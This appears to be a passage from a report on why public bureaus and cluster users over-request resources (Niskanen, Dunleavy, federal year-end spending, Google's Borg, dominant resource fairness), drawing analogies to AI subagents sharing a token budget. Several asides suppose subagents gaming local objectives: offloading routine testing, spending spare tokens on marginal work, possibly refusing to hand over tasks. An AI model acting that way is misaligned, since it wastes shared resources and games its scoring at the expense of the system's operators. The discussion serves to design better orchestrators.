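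*Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) reviews evidence on whether public employees vote for bigger government and finds no strong tendency to do so. In a survey of Michigan voters on proposals to limit taxes, both state employees and the general electorate preferred lower state spending. State and local employees wanted local spending to rise slightly, while private-sector voters wanted it to fall. In US elections, public employees leaned only modestly toward the Democrats, whom the researchers treated as the party of government growth.

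### Whether growth pays

Niskanen assumed in 1968 that an official's salary rises with the bureau's budget. *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (Johnson and Libecap, 1989) tested this on US federal white-collar employees and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its salaries.

Their later account describes how they used data on 15,000 employees on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, in 1980 and 1985 to estimate how much pay had changed in each of 45 agencies, after allowing for differences between the employees. They then compared these changes with the growth of each agency's staff. Only one of the many versions of the test showed a positive and statistically significant effect of staff growth on pay. Even in that version, salaries at an agency that doubled in size would have risen by only 4.4% relative to those at an agency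 that did not grow. The effect disappeared when they left out the Department of Defense.

Civil service rules explain this. The federal government pays General Schedule employees under one national plan, and raises usually apply to everyone, so a growing agency can't offer its staff a better pay scale. Seniority counts for so much in promotions that many employees will advance whether or not the agency grows. New posts don't necessarily go to existing staff either, because outsiders can enter at every level.

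Johnson and Libecap also tested whether federal workers' pay rises when the whole government grows, not just their own agency. The pay raises that Congress granted from 1949 to 1990 followed inflation but had no significant relationship with the growth of the federal workforce. Over the same period, federal employment grew by 63% and state and local employment by 292%. If growth raised pay, state and local pay should have risen faster than federal pay, but average federal pay stayed between 1.22 and 1.39 times the state and local average.

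Federal employees also behaved as if they had little to gain. Some theorists had predicted that public employees would vote in unusually large numbers because their incomes depend on the size of government. In 1984, 77% of federal employees said they had voted, against 65% of private-sector employees. But once Johnson and Libecap controlled for other differences that affect turnout, such as education and age, working for the federal government had no significant effect on voting in either 1984 or 1986. Working for local government raised the probability of voting by about 6% in 1984 and 9% in 1986. They attribute part of this difference between local and federal employees to patronage, which lasted longer in state and local government and gave employees there more reason to fear losing their jobs after an election.

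Federal employees had found an easier way to raise their pay. Supervisors can reclassify a job to a higher grade even if the agency isn't growing, and government auditors estimated in 1983 that 14.3% of the positions they examined were graded too high. Johnson and Libecap calculated that between 1980 and 1985 this practice added 3% to the typical employee's salary beyond what Congress had authorized. That is about two-thirds of the raise employees would have gotten from a doubling of their agency's size, according to the most favorable estimate.

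This pattern fits Niskanen's revised model better than his first, because officials who control how the money is spent can benefit even if the budget stays the same size. *Controlando al “burócrata maximizador del presupuesto”* (Cornejo Rallo, 2021) describes a similar dynamic in Chile. The Chilean budget office limits both the number of employees in each agency and the total it can spend on them. But the head of an agency can move contract staff to higher grades, at first paying for this with money saved from vacant posts. When the vacancies are filled, the higher grades remain, so the agency eventually needs a bigger budget. Heads who don't want to run a larger agency may still do this because a union presses them, because good people would otherwise leave, or because they think the staff deserve more.

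Evidence from Europe is similar, if less detailed. In *Bureaucrats and Budgeting Benefits*, Hood, Huby and Dunsire (1984) examined whether officials in British central departments benefited when budgets grew between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. They found the link neither clearly demonstrable nor universal, but did not dismiss it altogether. More recently, in a study reported in EconPol's *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?*, more than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany made a series of hypothetical choices. These officials had a lot of discretion but no important pay or career incentives, and their decisions depended largely on intrinsic motivation.

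The studies of pay count against the claim that officials in general have a financial interest in their bureau's growth, but they provide much less evidence about bureau heads, who decide what to ask for in Niskanen's model. Johnson and Libecap's sample consists of ordinary white-collar employees. A head may gain reputation, power or a better next job from growth even if nobody's salary changes.

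### Shaping the bureau instead of enlarging it

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy thought that the people at the top of a bureau had the least reason to want a larger budget. He set out to refute the economists' account of bureaucracy but ended up building a rival model of the same kind, which he presented most fully in a 1991 book. He kept the assumptions that officials pursue their own interests and that politicians depend on bureaus for information about costs, but dropped the assumption that a bureau acts as one person.

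In Dunleavy's model, a budget increase is a collective good for the officials in a bureau. Everyone shares the benefit whether or not they worked for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose an increase would be worth $2,000 to each of 500 officials, and one of them could raise the chance of getting it by one percentage point. The increase would be worth a million dollars to the officials together, but that official's own expected gain from trying is only $20. The official would probably benefit more from spending the time on getting a more interesting assignment.

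Influence in a bureau rises with rank, so senior officials could do more than anyone else to win a budget increase. But their pay and security are already good, and they would bear most of the trouble of fighting for it. Dunleavy also distinguished the *core budget*, which pays for the bureau's own staff and running costs, from the *program budget*, which also includes money the bureau passes on to other public bodies. A ministry that sends most of its money to local councils can double its program budget without hiring anyone, and its senior officials gain little from the increase while facing more risk of a scandal.

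Dunleavy concluded that senior officials would rather change what their bureau does than make it bigger. In his *bureau-shaping* model, they prefer small, elite units close to political power, where they give advice and design policy. The model predicts that they will often support moving routine work to separate agencies or contractors, even though this shrinks their own staff. Officials in Niskanen's model would oppose such a move.

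From 1988, the British government moved much of its routine work into separate agencies under a program called Next Steps, while policy advice stayed with the ministries. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because Margaret Thatcher's government launched the program, and officials would have had to carry it out even if they disliked it. To tell whether senior officials favored the change or only complied with it, a researcher needs to know what they wanted before ministers decided.

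The findings of Hood and colleagues are consistent with Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model, since he predicts a link between budget and benefit in some bureaus and not in others. Job regrading in the United States is also consistent with it, because regrading improves officials' conditions without requiring a larger workforce. But both are also consistent with Niskanen's revised model, in which officials want slack. Dunleavy's predictions are distinctive only when officials have the chance to give work away.

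A subagent is unlikely to seek prestige, but it could still behave somewhat like one of Dunleavy's officials if its training rewarded some kinds of work more than others. A coding subagent graded only on new features might pass routine testing to a helper, which would increase the number of agents even though nobody wanted a larger system.

### Whether budgets come out too large

Surveys and pay records concern motives. Another group of tests ignores motives and asks whether government spending has the pattern that the model predicts.

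The crudest evidence is the growth of government. Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites Thomas Borcherding's estimate that increases in public demand, predicted from income, wealth and population, explain only about half of the public sector's growth. Ambitious officials may account for some of the other half, but that half also includes the effects of anything else Borcherding's variables failed to capture, such as well-organized lobbies and changes in what voters expect.

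In 1981 the economist Thomas McGuire published what he described as the first direct tests of the theory. He showed that if Niskanen is right, demand for public services should appear *elastic*, and he used this prediction in his tests. Demand is elastic if a one percent change in price changes the quantity bought by more than one percent.

A simplified version of the weather service shows why. The legislature values $Q$ thousand forecasts at $20Q - Q^2$ million dollars, as before, but now every thousand forecasts cost the same amount, $c$. A budget-maximizing bureau expands until the forecasts are worth only what they cost:

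$$20Q - Q^2 = cQ \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = 20 - c.$$

At a cost of 12, the bureau supplies 8,000 forecasts for 96. If the cost falls by 10%, to 10.8, it supplies 9,200 for 99.36. Output rises by 15%, so the total budget rises even though each forecast is cheaper. The budget must rise whenever cost limits the bureau, because the bureau uses every saving to expand and the legislature will pay more for the larger output. A sponsor that controlled its own purchases might spend less instead. If police patrols became 10% cheaper, for example, a town might buy 4% more of them and keep the rest of the saving.

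McGuire compared the prediction with existing research on government spending and found that it did not hold. A second set of predictions, about how an agency's demand for labor responds to wages, also failed. These results count against Niskanen's basic case. They are less damaging to the case in which the sponsor's demand sets the limit, because output in that case doesn't respond to cost. In the example, once the cost is below 10, the bureau supplies 10,000 forecasts for 100 however much further the cost falls.

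The model fit school budget votes in Oregon much better. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied these votes in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Officials in each school district proposed a budget, and voters could only accept or reject it. If they rejected it, the district received an amount set by state law, which in some districts was too little to keep the schools running properly.

Suppose the deciding voter in a district wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $7 million, the voter will accept anything up to $13 million, because both amounts are $3 million away from $10 million. If the fallback is $4 million, the voter will accept up to $16 million. The table compares officials who propose the most the deciding voter will accept with officials who propose what that voter wants.

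| Fallback ($ million) | Budget if officials want the most they can get | Budget if officials propose what the voter wants |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 7 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 |

In the last row, voters would reject any increase, so ambitious officials avoid a vote and keep the 12 that the law allows. At the top of the table, a worse fallback leads to a larger budget, whereas the fallback would make no difference if voters were in control. Romer and Rosenthal found the pattern in the first column of budgets, with higher spending where the fallback was low enough to threaten the schools.

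The Oregon test comes closest of those described here to Niskanen's mechanism. It shows that officials who control the proposal can and do get larger budgets than voters would choose. However, Oregon's rules were unusually favorable to officials because voters could not amend the proposal and the fallback could be disastrous. Cornejo Rallo cites the political scientist Terry Moe's view that the most reasonable fallback in ordinary budgeting is the existing budget rather than nothing.

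Most agencies also face a sponsor that can change the proposal. In *Budget Requests and Agency Head Selection Methods*, Clarke followed more than 500 agencies in thirteen US states and found that governors gave more support to the budget requests of elected agency heads from their own party. These agencies' budgets also grew more than those of agencies whose elected heads came from the opposing party. An agency's success thus depended partly on who made the request, a factor missing from a model in which the sponsor accepts the largest package that is worth its price.

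Comparisons with private firms test another part of the theory, that bureaus carry a lot of slack. If they do, firms should be able to do the same work for less. Miller and Moe noted that Niskanen's model became a foundation of the movement to contract out public services to private firms. In 2010, Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner published a meta-regression on the cost of waste collection and water supply, using results from earlier studies as the observations in a statistical analysis. They found no systematic saving from private production. Results varied with the period, the service and the policy environment.

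This is fairly good evidence against the idea that public bureaus are always more wasteful than firms. It doesn't show that bureaus have no slack, because a firm with a local monopoly may be wasteful too or may keep the savings as profit. It also barely tests Niskanen's original claim that a bureau produces too much at the lowest possible cost, because the amount of rubbish usually limits how much a town can collect.

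### Why a request is weak evidence of a wish for size

Tests support the claim about bargaining better than the claims about motive. Budgets are too large, at least in Oregon's schools, when officials make a final offer and refusing it would hurt the sponsor. There is little evidence of oversized budgets where the sponsor can amend the offer or return to last year's budget. Many officials want their agencies to grow, but a good number don't, and those who do seldom seem to gain much pay from growth. Niskanen (1996) later called the framework of his 1971 book clearly incomplete.

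Agencies keep asking for more money, but several motives can lead to the same request, so these requests don't prove that officials want large budgets for their own sake. Suppose the weather service got 100 last year and now asks for 111. Its director may want to run a larger service, or may be convinced that better storm warnings would save lives. Or the service may need exactly 100, and its director expects the legislature to cut every request by a tenth. In that last case, the director asks for more only to keep the budget the same. In the theory that budgets change by small steps, as the public-administration scholar Jay Eungha Ryu describes it, officials moderate their requests but are still likely to ask for more than they might actually need.

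Belief in the task is a serious candidate because officials do seem to have firm views about policy. Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-level officials in Pakistan. Each official picked two priorities from a list of nine, such as education or poverty reduction, and divided a budget between them. The experimenters then changed how much of one priority the official had to give up to get more of the other. Most choices were consistent with an official maximizing a stable objective of the form

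$$U = \left[\alpha x^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) y^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts that go to the two priorities, $\alpha$ is the weight on the first, and $\rho$ measures how willing the official is to trade one for the other. When $\rho$ is 1, the official puts everything into whichever priority currently gives better value. When it is very negative, the official keeps the two in balance whatever the price. The officials covered the whole range. They had no opportunity to ask for a larger total, so the experiment doesn't measure an appetite for size, but it does show people who care, in a consistent way, about what the money achieves.

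Caring about results can itself lead to overspending. *Pro-social motivation, effort and the call to public service* cites Canice Prendergast's argument that officials who want to help may be too generous to the people their program serves. The evidence that this inflates budgets is mixed. McCaskill and colleagues report a 2013 experiment by Donald Moynihan in which people with a strong motivation to serve the public did not argue for significantly larger budget increases than others did. In the study of openness and altruism among state agency heads, those more concerned with a broad public interest tended to want less growth.

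These results probably differ from Prendergast's argument because serving the public isn't the same as serving one program. An official who thinks only about forecasts has no reason to stop asking for more money, but one who thinks about the whole state knows that schools would get less. Dolan's health executives thought about the whole state, since they could say that schools deserved an increase more than their own department did.

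The minimum-wage search subagent is much closer to the second. Its job is to find relevant studies, and it may not know what the coding and checking subagents could do with the same tokens, so it could ask for too many just by being thorough. Telling it to consider the whole system might restrain it, as concern for the whole seems to restrain some officials, but the orchestrator would have to supply both that instruction and information about competing needs.

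Offering to take work away could distinguish belief in a task from a wish for size. If another bureau can produce the same forecasts for less money, a director who cares about the forecasts should be willing to hand them over, but one who wants a large bureau should resist. An experimenter could similarly offer to let the search subagent pass half its search, along with half its tokens, to an equally good agent that costs less to run. If the subagent refused even when the handover used no extra resources and the results were sure to be the same, devotion to the task would not explain the refusal.

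## US federal agencies at the end of the budget year

An agency can waste money even if nobody in it wants a larger budget. Most of the money that Congress votes for US federal agencies each year expires on September 30, and agencies must return to the Treasury whatever they have not committed by then. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney 2017) studies how this deadline affects federal purchasing. An earlier version, a 2013 working paper of the same title, describes the method at length and differs in a few of its figures.

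### Saving for a storm that never comes

Their model divides the year into two halves. In the first half, the agency doesn't know how useful money will be in the second. Within each half, every extra dollar does less good than the one before.

Suppose a weather service has $12 million for the year. It has $4 million of urgent radar repairs in each half of the year, and there is a 50% chance that a severe storm in the second half will add another $4 million of urgent repairs. Urgent repairs are worth three times what they cost. Any other spending, such as on new office furniture, is worth half its cost.

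The service spends $4 million on repairs in the first half and saves $8 million. It will certainly need $4 million of that. The other $4 million is a reserve, and each dollar in it will be worth $3 if the storm comes and 50 cents if it doesn't, or $1.75 on average. It is therefore sensible for the service to keep the reserve and for the legislature to fund it.

If the storm never comes, the service reaches September with $4 million left. It would gain nothing by returning the money, so it spends the $4 million on furniture worth $2 million. With or without a storm, the service spends $4 million in the first half of the year and $8 million in the second, but in a calm year the second half's spending buys only slightly more value than the first half's.

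The director in this example didn't exaggerate the service's needs and may not want to run a bigger one. The agency in Liebman and Mahoney's model values each project exactly as much as Congress does. It wastes money only because it loses whatever it hasn't spent by the end of the year.

Officials may also worry that Congress will take unspent money as a sign that they need less and cut their next budget. Eichenauer (2016) notes in *December fever in public finance* that this fear is widespread, although there is no evidence that such cuts follow. The fear alone gives officials who only want to keep their current budget a reason to spend all of it.

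### The last week of September

Liebman and Mahoney studied 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Purchasing made up only about 15% of federal spending in 2009, but agencies have much more freedom over when to buy things than over when to pay salaries or pensions.

Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the budget year as in an average week of the rest of the year. *Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that the last week accounted for 8.7% of annual spending. If spending had been even, it would have accounted for 1.9%.

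The surge was largest for purchases that can plausibly be made at any time. The last week accounted for 28.6% of spending on the construction of buildings and other facilities but only 0.7% of spending on fuel. Agencies may not use this year's money to stock up on next year's fuel, but there is usually some work to do on a building. A former purchasing officer on the West Coast told the researchers that a call came at 9 p.m. every September 30, when the budget year had just ended on the East Coast. The caller asked whether the officer could spend anything in the remaining three hours.

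Congress contributes to the rush by passing budgets late, but the delays explain only a small part of it. From 2000 to 2009, Congress never passed all of its budgets on time, and the average delay was about ten weeks. Liebman and Mahoney estimated that a delay of that length raised the last month's share of spending by one percentage point, from a base of about 15%.

### How they measured quality

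A late purchase can still be a good one, so the researchers measured quality with data from the IT Dashboard, a public website that tracks the government's largest information-technology projects. Their sample had 686 projects with total planned costs of $130 billion. They counted a project as year-end if officials signed its first contract in the last seven days of September.

The website scores each project from 0 to 10 for cost, $C$, and for punctuality, $S$. The agency's chief information officer also rates from 1 to 5 how likely the project is to achieve its goals, and the website converts this to a score from 0 to 10, $E$. The overall rating is

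$$R = \min\left(\frac{E + C + S}{3},\; E\right),$$

so a good record on cost and punctuality can't lift a project above the officer's own judgment. A project that scores 10 for both but only 2.5 from the officer gets 2.5 overall.

Year-end projects had clearly lower ratings. The American Economic Association's summary reports that their odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times as high, while the working paper gave a range of 2.2 to 5.6. The summary also reports that 25.8% of year-end projects fell into the lowest category, compared with 3.0% of the others, but the working paper's chart gives these figures as shares of spending rather than of projects. The difference is large. Almost half of year-end spending went to projects in the bottom two of five categories, but these made up only 10.6% of year-end projects, or about ten of them. When every project counts equally, the fall in quality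 remains but is much smaller.

The officer's judgment accounts for nearly all of the difference, since year-end projects did about as well as others on cost and schedule. This weakens the finding less than it seems to, because managers can reset a target they have missed and then appear to be on time. A more serious concern is that officers may give projects low scores because they remember them as rushed. Liebman and Mahoney compared officers who had been at their agency for more than three years with newer ones, who were less likely to know when a project began. Both groups gave year-end projects lower ratings, though the estimates are imprecise.

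It is unclear whether agencies leave their worst projects until September or handle good ones badly in the rush. There is some evidence of haste. The share of contract spending that was open to competition but drew only one bid rose by 1.3 percentage points in the last week of the budget year, from a base of about 20%. The working paper had put the rise at 1.7 points.

A later study, *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (Fichtner and Albanese, 2018), found no fall in quality. It examined 208 technology projects from 2014 to 2017. Information officers rated the 57 that began in the last month of the budget year slightly higher than the rest, 4.11 against 3.90 on the five-point scale. The study used simple correlations that didn't account for differences between agencies or types of project, and it gave small projects the same weight as large ones. Its result doesn't overturn the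 earlier one, but it is a reason not to assume that year-end projects are always worse.

### The agency that could keep its money

In 1992 Congress gave the Department of Justice special permission to carry unspent money forward into a fund for technology and related projects. The working paper compares the share of spending that fell in the last week at Justice and elsewhere:

| | Technology | Everything else |
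|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

Justice rushed its other purchases about as much as other agencies did, so general caution probably does not explain its low figure for technology. Liebman and Mahoney describe Justice as having no year-end spike in technology spending, although 3.4% is still nearly twice what an even pace would produce.

There is much less evidence on quality. Only one of Justice's 15 technology projects on the website began in the last week of the year, and it had the highest rating of the 15. The difference from other agencies is statistically significant, but one project isn't enough to show that carry-over improves quality.

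Even the result on spending comes from a single agency, and the detailed contract data start 12 years after the rule changed, so there is no record of how Justice behaved before the change. Justice may have a smaller year-end rush because it buys different kinds of technology than other agencies do, or because its needs are easier to predict. The comparison makes it plausible that carry-over reduces the rush, but confirming that would require evidence from other agencies that gained or lost the same permission.

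### What carry-over could save

Liebman and Mahoney estimate that if Congress let agencies carry money forward, it could cut their budgets by 13% and still get the same value from their spending. This figure comes from a simulation, not from the Justice Department's experience. They adjusted their model until it reproduced the year-end surge in spending and fall in quality, then ran it again with agencies allowed to carry money forward. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as their explanation of why agencies hold money back.

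The gain also depends on Congress letting the agency keep its savings without cutting the next grant to offset them. Suppose the weather service carries its spare $4 million forward and Congress then grants it $8 million the next year instead of $12 million. The service starts that year with $12 million whether it saved or not, so it gains nothing by saving the money instead of buying furniture. Leaving the savings alone may be hard for Congress, since Senator Tom Coburn attacked the Justice Department in 2008 for keeping "unneeded and unspent money" that he thought belonged to taxpayers.

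Letting an agency keep half of what it saves doesn't solve the problem either. If a dollar saved becomes 50 cents next year, the agency still does better by spending the dollar now on something worth 60 cents. The savings also have to stay with the office that made them, or each office will use up its own share before another office gets it.

Congress could get most of the gain without allowing unlimited carry-over. In the simulation, a four-month grace period produced 90% of the full gain, and two-year budgets produced 64% (the working paper had put this at 70%). Carry-over produced more than half of the gain even with only a one-in-four chance that Congress would keep its word.

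However, Congress would lose some control over agencies, because it could no longer take back unspent money each year. Projects might also take longer, since a deadline forces officials to finish work they would otherwise put off.

### Carry-over in Britain and Austria

Britain provides the strongest evidence against this remedy. Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, argues that saving for emergencies does not explain the year-end surge in spending there. According to Baumann's online summary of the same title, British departments gained the right to carry money forward in 1998–99 but kept rushing to spend before the year ended. In every year since then, up to 2013–14, capital spending in the final month was above the monthly average, usually by a little more than half.

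Baumann also found that departments in Northern Ireland with the most predictable needs had the largest surges, the opposite of what Liebman and Mahoney's model implies. He thinks officials put off the effort of spending money well until their managers are about to judge them on it. He proposes a charge on spending that rises during the year. With a 20% charge in the second half, a department with £120 could buy £120 worth of goods in the first half but only £100 worth in the second.

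Carry-over may also fail because of distrust. Austria introduced it in 2009 to fight "December fever," as the Ministry of Finance's *General information on the Austrian Federal Budget Reform* calls it. *December fever rages* (Christl and Köppl-Turyna, 2017) still put December spending about 17% above the monthly average. *Carry-overs or leftovers?* (Korac, Moser and colleagues, 2019) found that Austrian officials were unsure whether they could keep and use what they saved. This fits Liebman and Mahoney's condition that savers must be able to trust the sponsor, but distrust doesn't explain the pattern in Northern Ireland.

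Eichenauer tested both explanations on contributions to aid funds from 27 wealthy countries and found no conclusive support for either. Surges were smaller in countries with more effective bureaucracies, which suggests that poor planning causes some of the rush. None of these explanations requires officials to want a larger agency.

Useful purchases can also cost more at the end of the year. *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year* (Klymak and Baumann, 2022) studied Ukrainian government auctions from 2017 to 2021. Firms bid at least 1% more in the last month of the year, and the paper estimates that suppliers' profit margins were about 7.5% higher in auctions with little competition.

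### A subagent with tokens to spare

Subagents might respond similarly to expiring budgets, though this is an inference from how agencies behave. Suppose the search subagent in the minimum-wage example has 300,000 tokens and keeps 60,000 in reserve in case an important study is hard to find, but then finds the study easily. Its unused tokens will expire when the run ends, and its local objective rewards a complete report without penalizing token use. It therefore scores better by reading another twenty marginal studies than by stopping, even if the coding subagent is running short. The search subagent would be overusing tokens without having overclaimed them, because its original allowance was reasonable.

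A subagent that ends with its task has little use for carried-over tokens. The orchestrator could instead return unused tokens to the shared budget and give the subagent credit for them when scoring its work. As with agencies, partial credit would still leave the subagent with an incentive to do some wasteful reading.

Basing a subagent's next allowance on what it last used creates a different problem. A search subagent that uses 240,000 tokens on one job might get only 240,000 for the next, and run out when a study is hard to find. This matters only if the agent is long-lived or a developer reuses its instructions.

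The orchestrator cannot easily ignore records of past use, because they are its best defense against inflated requests. But it could base each allowance on what many different subagents used for similar jobs, so that one subagent's savings would barely affect its own next allowance.

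## How users of shared computing clusters claimed resources

A computing cluster is a pool of machines that many teams share, and a program called a scheduler decides which jobs run and on which machines. Each team cares mostly about its own service and is little affected when its requests crowd out another team's. These teams are therefore the closest human parallel to subagents that have local objectives and draw on a shared budget. Companies that run large clusters also keep detailed logs of what each job requested and what it used.

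### Busy loops and misplaced work

*Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 conference talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two examples of users gaming the rules. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy to a certain level, such as 80%. Users added loops that did no useful work to their programs to make the processors look busy. At a cloud provider, users had separate quotas for "map" work, which processes pieces of a dataset, and "reduce" work, which combines the results. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran their map work in the reduce slots.

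The empty loops are a human version of reward hacking, because the company wanted useful work but measured activity. The second trick is less clearly wasteful, because the users had real work to do and the quota may have been badly set. The talk gives no company names or user counts, so these accounts show that gaming happens but not how common it is.

A scheduler designed to keep every machine as full as possible also gives users a reason to lie about what their tasks need. Ghodsi and colleagues imagine a cluster with 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and two users whose tasks each need 1 processor and 2 GB. Memory runs out after 50 tasks, when half the processors are still idle. If one user claims to need 2 processors per task, that user's tasks appear to fill the cluster. The scheduler gives them priority, and the honest user can end up with nothing.

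### What jobs requested and what they used

Most of the measured evidence comes from Google, whose scheduler is called Borg. A job there consists of one or more tasks, and its owner limits the processor time and memory each task may use. Google published logs from eight clusters, with about 96,400 machines, for May 2019. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) found in *Borg* that high-priority "production" work used only around 30% of the processor capacity allocated to it and about 65% of the memory.

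A service may need its full allocation at its busiest hour, so low average use doesn't prove that a request was too large. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, therefore compared each job's memory limit with a level of use near the day's peak. They also compared limits set by hand with limits set by Autopilot, a Google program that predicts a job's needs from its history. A task that runs out of memory may be killed, so they counted those failures too.

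| How the memory limit was set | Average share of the limit left unused | Out-of-memory failures per task per day |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, strictly enforced | 60% | 0.069 |
| By hand, flexibly enforced | 46% | 0.019 |
| By Autopilot, from a moving window of past use | 31% | 0.002 |
| By Autopilot, with machine learning | 23% | 0.013 |

Jobs with limits set by hand wasted more memory and failed more often than jobs that used Autopilot. Easy jobs might have been more likely to use Autopilot, so Rzadca and colleagues also followed 500 jobs that switched to it in the same month. The average share of memory these jobs left unused fell from 75% to 20%, and their total unused memory fell by the capacity of 1,708 machines.

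The evidence from Alibaba is more limited. Rzadca and colleagues cite an analysis of one of its clusters in which peak memory utilization never exceeded 80%.

Not everyone at Google requested too much. *Flex* (2020) examined an earlier set of logs, from May 2011, and found that most tasks used less than they had requested on average, but some low-priority tasks used far more. A low-priority task with a very small request could fit into a gap on a busy machine and then use whatever processor time was idle. A low request can therefore be as strategic as a high one if the scheduler lets small jobs in first. *10 Observations on Google Cluster Trace + 2 Measures for Cluster Utilization Enhancement* (2015) also notes that individual tasks' usage sometimes spiked well above their allocation, and infers that most users were not always over-requesting.

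### Caution and its price

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that many teams bought more quota than they needed, to protect themselves against shortages when their service grew. This was hoarding, although it was defensive. Teams also set high limits on individual tasks because Borg would normally kill a task that exceeded its memory limit.

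In early versions of Borg, a badly behaved task could slow down others on the same machine, so a few users inflated their requests to leave less room for other tasks. In the most extreme cases, users petitioned for machines of their own. Google later put every task in a container that the operating system controls, which removed much of the reason to keep other tasks away.

Google charges teams for the resources they reserve, whether or not they use them, and counts those resources against their quota. Rzadca and colleagues report that both measures had "only limited effect," because running short of resources usually cost a team far more than it could save by reserving less. Suppose an extra gigabyte costs $1 a day and removes a 2% daily risk of a crash that would cost $500. The gigabyte saves the team an average of $10 a day in crash costs, so it is worth reserving even if the team pays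 the full price.

Caution of that kind isn't really overclaiming. But Autopilot reduced both waste and failures, so a large part of the excess must have come from poor estimates. Large production jobs were switched only if their owners agreed, and the owners who agreed gave up their surplus once a program did the estimating. That suggests they hadn't wanted the surplus for its own sake. The evidence is weaker for teams that didn't switch, since any team that did want a surplus for its own sake would have been among them.

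Google also lends out memory and processor time that a job has reserved but isn't using. Borg initially sets its estimate of a new task's use at the task's full limit. After five minutes, it gradually lowers the estimate to actual use plus a safety margin, and low-priority work can use the difference. About 20% of the work in a typical cluster ran this way. An orchestrator could do something similar by granting tokens in installments. If running out of tokens only pauses a subagent until it gets more, the subagent has less reason to request extra as a precaution.

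### Dominant resource fairness

Better estimates help when users ask for too much out of caution, but they don't stop a user who lies to get more. When users share a single resource, a rule called *max-min fairness* removes the incentive to lie. It gives every user an equal share, and if someone wants less, it divides the remainder among the others. If one of three users wants only 20% of the processors, the other two get 40% each. The first user already has everything it can use, so it gains nothing by claiming more.

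An equal share is harder to define when some tasks need mostly processors and others mostly memory. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi et al., 2011) bases its definition on each user's *dominant resource*, the one of which the user needs the largest fraction of the total supply. The rule gives every user the same fraction of their own dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible.

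In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors. Under the rule, A runs 3 tasks, which take 3 processors and 12 GB, and B runs 2, which take 6 processors and 2 GB. Each user gets two thirds of its dominant resource. Neither can use the remaining 4 GB, because no processors are left.

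If A lies about what its tasks need, it can run fewer of them:

| What A claims each task needs | What A receives | Tasks A can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (the truth) | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 1 processor, 6 GB | 2.25 processors, 13.5 GB | 2.25 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 3 GB | 3.6 processors, 10.8 GB | 2.7 |

Claiming 6 GB gets A more memory but fewer processors, which it also needs. No lie can help A. To run more than 3 tasks, it would need more than 3 processors and more than 12 GB, which is over two thirds of the memory. The rule would then have to give B more than two thirds of the processors, or over 6, and together they would need more than the 9 available.

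Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, express the common share $x$ in one formula. Let $d_{ir}$ be user $i$'s demand for resource $r$ as a fraction of the total supply, divided by its demand for its dominant resource measured in the same way. Then

$$x = \frac{1}{\max_r \sum_i d_{ir}}.$$

In the example, A's values are 1/2 for processors and 1 for memory, and B's are 1 and 1/6. Processors have the larger sum, 3/2, so $x$ is 2/3.

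The rule is strategy-proof, and Parkes and colleagues proved that a group of users can't all gain by lying together either. It also guarantees that each user does at least as well as with an equal slice of the whole cluster. Half the cluster would let A run only 2.25 tasks and B only 1.5. No user would rather have another's allocation, and nobody could get more without someone else getting less. In their 2018 lecture *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters*, Stoica and Ghodsi called the rule the de facto scheduler in Hadoop and Mesos, two widely used cluster systems. Metin (2025) attributes its wide adoption to these properties. Google relied on priorities and purchased quotas instead.

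These guarantees depend on assumptions that real clusters only partly meet. One is that each user needs resources in fixed proportions and can use a fraction of a task. Parkes and colleagues showed that if only whole tasks are useful, no strategy-proof rule can both avoid waste and leave everyone at least as well off as an equal split. Another assumption is that the resources form one pool. In *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, Wang, Li and Liang (2014) divide the same 9 processors and 18 GB between two machines, one with 1 processor and 14 GB and the other with 8 processors and 4 GB. A can then run only two tasks, because most of the memory is on the machine with a single processor.

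The user must also know what its tasks need, and many engineers at Google had trouble with this. A user gains nothing by claiming resources it can't use, but the rule doesn't penalize it for using its full share on work that is barely worth doing.

### Charging for displaced work

Suppose the orchestrator has ten blocks of computing time, and the coding and search subagents could each use all ten. Each block adds 60 to the value of the answer if the coding subagent uses it and 40 if the search subagent does. An equal split adds 500, but giving all ten blocks to the coding subagent would add 600. Dominant resource fairness still gives each subagent five blocks, because the rule doesn't factor in the value of their work.

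Parkes and colleagues found that, even if everyone's share counts equally, the rule sometimes achieves only about $1/m$ of the best possible total when there are $m$ resources. They proved that every strategy-proof rule in their setting, which has no payments, has the same weakness.

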